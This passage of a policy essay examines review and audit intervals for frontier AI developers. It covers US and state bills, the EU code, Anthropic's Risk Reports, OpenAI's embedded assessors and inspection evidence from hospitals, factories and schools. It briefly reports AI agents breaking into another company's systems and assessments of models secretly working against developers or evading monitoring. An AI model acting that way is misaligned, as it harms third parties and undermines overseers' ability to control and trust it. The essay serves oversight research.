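The first six-monthly report might not be due until 27 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 December, to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO with room for a client then got its licence on 1 April 2028, very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report would presumably be due by 1 October 2029. The simpler compliance audits would have begun in July 2028.

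Some delay is hard to avoid, because no licensed IVOs exist yet and a rushed licensing process would probably admit weak ones. It is less clear why a developer needs a full year to hire an assessor that is already available. The duty also has no latest start date, so it never begins if no IVO with spare capacity gets a licence.

As of December 2026, the bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day. Its lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December as part of a larger package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its supporters include OpenAI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Crowell & Moring's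 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

The bill will probably change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

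Rewriting the bill could also affect the Illinois audit. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. On the timetable above, Congress could have displaced the Illinois audit requirement six months before the first audit was due, with no federal audit due for another year. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

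The stronger law would not always be easy to identify. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties than the federal compliance audit does, but the federal bill has higher fines and, for the largest companies, an adequacy assessment. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. The Illinois agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits, and a developer that declares it will follow that law then counts as complying with the Illinois one.

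Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would tie the schedule to releases. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to evaluate a powerful model before its first release or after a substantial modification. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. Because the deadline applies to the agency, it protects developers from indefinite delay, but if the agency is understaffed, they could release models before the evaluation is finished.

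### Summaries every three months

The shortest fixed interval in these laws applies to self-assessments. Illinois requires large developers to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. California has a similar rule, and the federal bill would create one. A separate schedule for internal use makes sense because a developer may run a model inside the company, including to help build the next one, well before any customer sees it, so a check timed to product releases would come too late.

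Developers submit the summaries every three months by default, but in Illinois and California they can specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The Illinois wording includes the agency's agreement, but one can read it as applying only to later updates. The FRONTIER Act clearly requires the Under Secretary to agree to any other schedule. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders probably won't know how often a company reports.

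### Why California and New York have no audit

Legislators in California and New York considered yearly outside audits and dropped them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them from 2026. An early version of SB 53, which became law in California in 2025, would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act first included a yearly independent audit but removed it before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

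Each large developer must still review its framework at least once a year. In California, the developer updates the framework "as appropriate" and has 30 days to publish any material change, with its reasons. If it decides that nothing needs changing, it publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish a careful review that found no problems from no review at all. This makes the yearly deadline very hard to enforce.

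The case for not requiring audits was stronger in 2025 than it is now. There were few qualified auditors and no agreed standard for their work, so compulsory audits might have produced expensive reports of little value. Both laws also make it an offence for a developer to break its own published framework. But without an auditor, discovering a breach depends on employees being willing to report their employer, or on an investigation after something has gone wrong.

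### Six months and five years in the European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Developers that don't sign must show compliance some other way. A signatory must assess its own framework every twelve months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The assessment must cover both whether the signatory followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate, which is more than Illinois requires of its outside auditors.

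For its most capable models, a signatory must also update its safety report to the European Commission's AI Office at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. Six months is also the longest interval in the federal US bill, but under the code the developer writes the report. The code calls for outside evaluators to test models in many cases, but it doesn't require outside audits of the company on a schedule. The AI Office reads the reports and can ask questions, so how well they are checked depends a good deal on whether the office has enough specialists to challenge them.

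Article 44 of the same Act sets much longer periods, which are easy to misapply. They limit how long a certificate for a "high-risk" AI system may last. Certificates last up to four years for systems in sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and up to five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The body that issued the certificate can extend it for another term only after reassessing the system. It must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the fault in time.

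These certificates cover particular systems, not frontier developers as companies. A certified medical device is supposed to stay much as it was when it was assessed, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Auditors also return during the certificate's term to check the maker's quality system, as in the ISO cycle. A frontier developer changes its models and safeguards constantly, so the certificates' four- or five-year terms are a poor guide to how long its audits should remain valid.

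### New York City's yearly audit in practice

The best evidence on what happens after a law requires yearly AI audits comes from New York City. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit before using the tool and must tell candidates about the tool.

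Under this rule, an audit is valid for one year. An employer can have the audit done at any time, but it can't use the tool without a valid one. On paper, this deadline is stronger than the one in Illinois because it is clear on any given day whether the last audit is too old.

Few employers appear to have complied. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some will have used no tool that the law covers, and the city's rules define those tools narrowly enough for an employer to decide that its software only informs a human's choice and is therefore exempt. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an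 outsider cannot tell whether such an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Few complaints were likely, since rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

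Illinois should have less trouble with companies quietly deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. It will cover a handful of large developers instead of thousands of employers, and a developer's computing and revenue are much easier to establish than the role of hiring software. The state will also publish a list of the developers that file, so a missing one would be conspicuous. Enforcement is the bigger worry, because Illinois also relies on one public office to act, and that office will have no date after which a missing report is late. The state's emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the Act in a report due by 1 January 2029, when Tessaly's first audit report would have been public for less than two months.

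## What recurring reviews have AI developers committed to?

AI companies have also set their own review schedules, and some of these reviews are more frequent than those required by law. Anthropic has promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, while Illinois will require an audit once a year. But a company can change its own promise much more easily than a legislature can amend a law, and Anthropic has already changed its own.

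### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as version 3 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In this self-assessment, staff describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The report covers every model Anthropic has released, and any internal model it thinks could pose much greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones.

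Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other companies' models already pose.

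A Risk Report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, even the newest facts in the old one will be about seven months old by then, compared with 15 months under Corvane's yearly audit.

Anthropic added the 30-day allowance on 8 July 2026, explaining that staff could then be thorough without having to work in last-minute changes. It used the whole allowance almost immediately. The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. (He writes a widely read newsletter on AI.)

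The intervals in earlier versions applied to model tests. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months, and sooner if "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, grew fourfold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Version 3 replaced these tests with reports on the company's models and safeguards as a whole, so the change from "six months" to "three to six months" doesn't mean that Anthropic now tests its models more often.

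Less now depends on the results of these reviews, too. In version 2, Anthropic committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In version 3, it promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Under the new version, an unfavorable Risk Report no longer stops training or release by itself, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do.

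### When Anthropic must bring in an outsider

Anthropic has to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions. First, it covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that is part of a rough doubling in the speed of AI progress. Second, its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves.

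These conditions are very narrow, but since April 2026 Anthropic has also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand a review of any Risk Report, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not used this power for the August report. Anthropic defends its caution by pointing out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and it calls the practice an experiment.

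When a review takes place, Anthropic sends the reviewer a nearly complete report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. If the board received a report on 1 February 2027, the reviewer would have it by 8 February and should publish by 10 March. The chief executive would have approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and trust consider a report, which would make a critical review more useful.

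In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR, whose evaluators had seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the review in May, along with an updated version that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the report and reached the same conclusion. The review was an adequacy assessment of one section of the report, and Anthropic's own rules had not required it.

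Anthropic also promises a compliance audit by a third party "on approximately an annual basis". The audit reviews procedures rather than outcomes, which critics of Anthropic's framework have called too narrow. As with the Illinois audit, it is hard to say exactly when it would be overdue. The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has mostly timed outside checks to product releases. Since GPT-4, it has given independent testers early versions of its models, and their results add to its own tests under the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy. The checks therefore happen when customers most need them, but a model used only inside the company may go a long time without an outside test, even if staff use it every day to build its successor.

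In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In the February 2025 version, it dropped these intervals and committed only to testing its most powerful models "regularly", so outsiders could no longer tell when a test was late.

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also took part in a joint review by METR in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the companies as a whole, not only particular models. METR designed the review to recur periodically rather than follow model releases. It wrote each company a private report, and each company then approved which of its non-public information METR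 could publish. This is probably the closest thing yet to a recurring outside review of several developers, but it depends on each of them agreeing to take part again.

The EU code of practice sets firmer dates for some of these companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed its safety chapter, so the code's yearly and six-monthly self-assessment deadlines apply to all four. Meta declined to sign.

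### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to bring outside evaluators into their offices, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. The pledges came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer.

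At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. They promised to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator", but the promise doesn't specify how often reviews must happen or who pays for them, so a company could claim to have kept it after paying for a single model evaluation.

Anthropic's arrangement is the more generous of the two. On 15 October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of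 information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish freely. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So when Anthropic says that an outside evaluator has examined a model, it helps to know which level of access the evaluator had.

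OpenAI's version came a month later and was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error); a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement | Public reporting planned |
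| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Public reporting planned |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are better than METR's for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval.

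OpenAI's four assessors do not yet have the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

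Von Arx's criticism seems to me to describe the access accurately, but a limited pilot is also a reasonable way to start if it leads to something larger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI plans further phases, but calling this one the "first phase" does not commit OpenAI to a date for the next. If Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to invite it back.

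Money could also affect that decision. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose, but Goodfire's financial independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea, which counts in favour of its independence.

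### How well the companies have kept their dates

| Promise | When due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models every three months | A round in 2024 | Three days late |
| Anthropic: Risk Report every three to six months | By 24 August 2026, counting from the start of version 3 | Published on 14 August |
| Anthropic: bring in outside evaluators | No date | METR's access announced 33 days after the pledge |
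| OpenAI: do the same | No date | Narrower pilot announced 65 days after the pledge |
| OpenAI: announce its assessors | "In the coming weeks", as of 9 October 2026 | Announced on 16 November |

Anthropic's record is decent but very short. It has met its current Risk Report deadline once, ten days early, and the next report is due by mid-February 2027. The three-day delay in 2024 was trivial. Anthropic's decision to double the interval afterwards matters more, because it shows how easily a company can respond to a missed deadline by choosing a later one.

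### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three linked their dismissal to their outside contacts and their safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

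Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

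OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

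Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps such matters private. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the November agreement suggests that it has not done so so far.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the episode could make later reviews worse. Employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired will probably say less, and the evaluator can't know what it missed. Written rules on what staff may share would help both sides. Anthropic has gone further by encouraging employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

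### What an internal auditor could add

An internal auditor is an employee who checks the company's work but does not run any of it. In banks and other large companies, the head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of the board, so that the managers under review can't easily cut the audit budget or hide a finding. The team ranks the company's controls by how much harm a failure would do, and tests the most important ones most often. It also checks whether managers have fixed earlier problems.

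At Corvane, the internal auditor might test the biology filter every month, check the escalation procedure every quarter and review the rules for approving releases once a year. If Corvane loosened its filter in March 2028, the internal auditor could find out in April 2028, but the outside auditor's report on that year wouldn't appear until April 2029. The outside auditor could repeat a sample of the monthly tests and use the time saved for harder questions, such as whether Corvane was worrying about the right threats.

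The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its first Risk Report during that period. A monthly test of whether the filters were running everywhere they should be might have found the gap within weeks, but only if the test covered the contractors' system.

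Anthropic promises to review its own compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy "regularly", without giving an interval, and to update the board every quarter on staff reports of possible violations. But the Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the policy and receives many of those reports. Staff can report to another executive instead, which helps, but is not the same as having someone whose only job is to check compliance.

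Internal audit can shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed between outside audits, but it can't replace them, because the company employs the auditor and decides what to publish. An internal auditor may also share the managers' blind spots.

### Should companies set their own dates?

The best argument for voluntary schedules is that nobody knows the right interval yet, and companies can learn quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews, an improvement that took effect about two months after the rewrite. Anthropic's complaint that testing every three months kept staff busy running tests instead of improving them was also plausible. If a law had fixed that interval, Anthropic might have had to keep producing poor tests until the law changed.

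The argument against is that the company can move the date when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could extend the interval between Risk Reports on the day one was due. I don't think this is likely, since employees and journalists would notice and Anthropic cares about its reputation. But a company in financial trouble, or in a close race with a competitor, might care less.

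The laws on published frameworks may do little to enforce review deadlines. California penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, but Anthropic addresses some of that law's requirements in a separate compliance document, so publishing a Risk Report late would not necessarily violate the law.

Companies could make their review dates more credible and keep most of their flexibility by shortening intervals immediately but lengthening them only after the next review has been published on the old schedule. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have moved from three months to six in 2024, but only after one more round of tests on the three-month schedule.

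## Does performance slip between audits?

Anthropic doubled the interval between its model tests in 2024, and any company that does this assumes that little will go wrong in the extra months. The best measurements of what happens between inspections come from hospitals, restaurants, factories and schools, not from AI developers. People there seem to take more care around an inspection, but there is much less evidence that standards then slide steadily until the next one.

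### One hospital over four years

Joint Commission International accredits hospitals outside the United States and surveys them every three years, on dates they know in advance. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (2014), Devkaran and O'Farrell divided this cycle into four phases and tested predictions about compliance in each. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (2015), they followed 27 measures at a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi, using a random sample of patient records from every month between January 2009 and December 2012. The survey took place in December 2009, so they had one year of figures before it and three years after.

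The hospital's compliance, averaged over 17 of the measures, started at about 70%, rose steeply as the survey approached, and dropped after the surveyors left. It then stayed around 90% for three years, until the next survey would have been due.

Devkaran and O'Farrell also report that the trend worsened significantly after the survey in 13 of the 27 measures and improved in only one. That sounds like decay, but mostly it isn't. They fitted this equation to each measure:

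*Y = a + bt + cS + dm*

*Y* is the score in a given month, *t* counts months from the start, *S* is 0 before the survey and 1 after it, and *m* counts months since the survey. The monthly change is *b* before the survey and *b + d* after it, and *c* is the sudden change at the survey. A large negative *d* can mean that performance is falling, or only that a rapid rise has ended.

| Measure | Fitted starting level | Monthly change before the survey | Monthly change after it |
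|---|---|---|---|
| Pain reassessments completed | 33% | +7.02 points | −0.26 points |
| Anaesthesia consent forms completed | 55% | +5.02 points | +0.07 points |
| Anaesthesia care plans completed | 77% | +2.61 points | +0.13 points |
| Safety "time-out" before surgery | 26% | +7.51 points | +0.15 points |

All four are among the 13 measures whose trend worsened. Staff had been improving by up to seven points a month, and afterwards the scores were nearly flat. Staff couldn't have kept improving that fast for long, because the scale ends at 100%.

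The equation probably exaggerates the sudden drop too. Six of the seven measures that got significantly worse right after the survey are percentages, and for all six the straight line fitted to the earlier months would have passed 100% by about October 2009. The estimated 15-point fall for anaesthesia consent forms, for example, is measured from a line that had reached about 115%. The averaged monthly scores do dip, so performance probably did fall, but by less than the coefficients suggest.

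Devkaran and O'Farrell blame the three-year cycle for the loss of momentum in the anaesthesia measures, saying it gave staff no reason to keep improving. But if staff had simply stopped caring, the scores should have kept falling through 2010 and 2011. A more likely explanation is that much of the preparation consisted of new forms and routines, which staff kept using after the surveyors left.

This evidence comes from one hospital, with no comparison hospital. Managers had started a surgical safety programme in July 2009 and a medication-error project that September, and might have done both without a survey. Applicants also have to show four months of compliance beforehand, so some of the rise was required in order to apply. Most of the measures track whether staff completed a task or a form, and the death rate did not change significantly. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve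 the quality of healthcare*, which used a control group, reports no significant gain from accreditation.

### While the inspectors are in the building

Accreditation surveyors visit US hospitals without notice, so staff can't prepare for a particular week. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared outcomes for patients admitted during survey weeks and other weeks. They used data from 2008 to 2012 on 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. That is roughly one fewer death per 550 patients.

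The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated the fall at 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to substantial. The number of admissions did not change noticeably, which makes it less likely that hospitals were turning patients away that week.

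Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Barnett, in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. His colleague Jena suggested that doctors may have been concentrating harder. The researchers estimated that the same vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths in large teaching hospitals. That estimate seems optimistic because it assumes staff can stay as vigilant all year as they were for one week.

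The result means an audit visit can overstate ordinary performance. Suppose Corvane's engineers follow the escalation procedure 70% of the time in ten months of the year, and 90% of the time in the two months around an audit. The yearly average is 73%, but an auditor who watches them at work will see 90%. The gap arises because the auditor never sees a normal month, not because performance has worsened since the last audit.

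Restaurant inspections give a better idea of how much difference a short warning makes. Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping centres often contain several restaurants, and a health inspector may check a number of them on one trip. The first restaurant has no warning, but the others may hear that the inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) found that the same establishments received 21% more demerits and 31% more citations for critical violations when they were inspected first than when they were inspected later.

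Some of this gap may come from tired inspectors, who tend to cite fewer violations as their working day goes on, so a restaurant inspected fourth that day might do better for that reason. But *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) also found a gap in Los Angeles, though a smaller one. Surprise inspections there turned up 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. In both cities the gap was wider for serious violations than for the broader measure, perhaps because staff can fix some dangerous faults in minutes, such as by throwing out food left too warm.

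### More inspections do not always help

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether inspecting factories more often improves their behavior. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the same name.

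In the experiment, the chosen plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance increased only slightly. Counts of inspections and citations are therefore poor measures of whether an audit programme makes anyone safer.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Before the experiment, the regulator used its own judgement to choose which plants to inspect. Half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they went largely to plants that the regulator had good reason to leave alone. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Duflo and colleagues add that the regulator had poor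 information about pollution, so even its chosen visits could have been better targeted.

Evidence from California is more favourable to inspection. The state's workplace safety agency inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not inspected, using data from 1996 to 2006. All had at least ten employees and a single site. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable harm to sales, jobs or firm survival.

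The word "randomized" in the title slightly overstates the study's design. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Reviewers in a Department of Labor assessment therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence as moderate, but accepted that inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

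These results are compatible, because the Californian study compared one inspection with none, while the Gujarat study compared more inspections with fewer. The first visit in years may reveal an obvious hazard, such as a missing machine guard, but another visit to a plant the regulator already knows may reveal nothing new. The Californian figures are also evidence against a quick relapse, since they cover the four years after an inspection, according to *The evidence is in*, an article that quotes Toffel. A four-year average could hide a strong effect that faded, but a 9.5% reduction would be unlikely if firms had returned to their old habits within a few months.

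For AI developers, this means doubling the number of audits is not obviously better than improving the existing ones. If Corvane's auditor checks the same yes-or-no list twice a year, the second visit will probably find little. A visit that focuses on the new model, or on the controls that failed last time, is more likely to find problems.

### Thirteen years without an inspection

England tried the opposite policy from 2012 to 2020. The government exempted primary and secondary schools rated "outstanding", the highest of four grades, from routine inspection. The schools inspectorate, Ofsted, could still visit if it had concerns. When the exemption ended, 43% of the 3,400 outstanding schools had gone at least ten years without a full, graded inspection.

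Ofsted resumed full inspections of these schools in 2021. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers the first 371, last inspected more than 13 years earlier on average. Only 17% kept the top grade, while 62% dropped to "good" and 21% fell below that.

| Schools | Outstanding | Good | Lower grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly exempt primary schools, 2021/22 | 14% | 65% | 21% |
| All primary schools, latest grade | 15% | 74% | 10% |
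| Formerly exempt secondary schools, 2021/22 | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| All secondary schools, latest grade | 18% | 62% | 20% |

A primary school once rated "outstanding" was no more likely than other primary schools to be rated "outstanding", and about twice as likely to fall below "good". After 13 years, parents could learn almost nothing from the top grade. Ofsted warns that the comparisons are not like-for-like, partly because the other schools' grades come from different years and different versions of the inspection.

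The first schools were not typical of the exempt group, because Ofsted deliberately started with those that had waited longest. If ratings go out of date, these schools should have done worst, and later results fit that explanation. Ofsted's *Main findings* for 2022/23 reports that 20% of formerly exempt schools kept the grade that year. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* gives 40% for 2023/24, and Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) gives 30% for the whole period from 2021 to 2024. The 17% figure is therefore real but easy to misuse as an estimate for all exempt schools.

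The order of inspection may not explain all of the recovery. Ofsted told Whittaker there was "no clear reason" for it, but suggested that its events for outstanding schools might have helped. A former senior inspector thought colleagues had become gentler after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a head teacher's death. Others pointed out that schools inspected soon after the pandemic had a harder time, and that schools learn what inspectors want.

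It is also unclear how much the schools themselves had declined. Ofsted had made the top grade harder to get in 2019, and about a fifth of the exempt schools had earned theirs in a lighter kind of inspection used between 2006 and 2009. Schools Week's *Outstanding schools not inspected for 15 years downgraded in first Ofsted reports* quotes Chris Russell, Ofsted's national director of education, as saying that a lower grade didn't mean a school had got worse recently and that it could have improved. However, FFT Education Datalab looked at 104 formerly outstanding secondary schools and found that their new grades broadly matched how much progress their pupils made, with some overlap between grades.

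A school's old rating can be wrong by current standards because the school declined, the standard rose or the first inspectors were too generous. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the rating. Someone choosing an audit interval needs to know it, because more frequent inspections would catch a decline but wouldn't correct an inspection that was too light.

Ofsted had also monitored the exempt schools remotely, using exam results, staffing data and complaints. Repeated checks on the 371 schools had not given it enough cause to visit. Of the inspections it did make during the exemption, mostly because of concerns, 71% ended with the school losing its top grade. Among the 371 schools, 83% lost it. The tougher standard accounts for some of this, but the checks did not identify the schools that still deserved their rating.

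### Announced visits and surprise samples

Devkaran and O'Farrell recommend unannounced surveys to keep hospitals always ready, though they concede that such methods were relatively untested. The restaurant results support this recommendation, since even a short warning seems to hide some serious faults. But the Abu Dhabi hospital made most of its gains while preparing for a survey whose date it knew, so switching to surprise visits could lose some of that benefit.

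Surprise visits would also be awkward at a frontier developer. An auditor needs security clearance from the company, access to confidential systems and time with a few busy people. If Corvane's head of safeguards is abroad when the auditor arrives, both sides lose a day. An adequacy assessment depends on long conversations about which threats the company considered and why, and people can be just as honest when those conversations are scheduled.

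Corvane's auditor could announce a visit for January 2028 but wait until then to pick 20 random days of 2027 and ask for the biology filter's logs from those days. Preparing for the visit wouldn't change how the filter had worked months earlier. If the filter was off for 60 days of the year, the sample would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. If it was off for a week, the chance would be only about one in three, so catching short failures requires a bigger sample or an automatic alarm.

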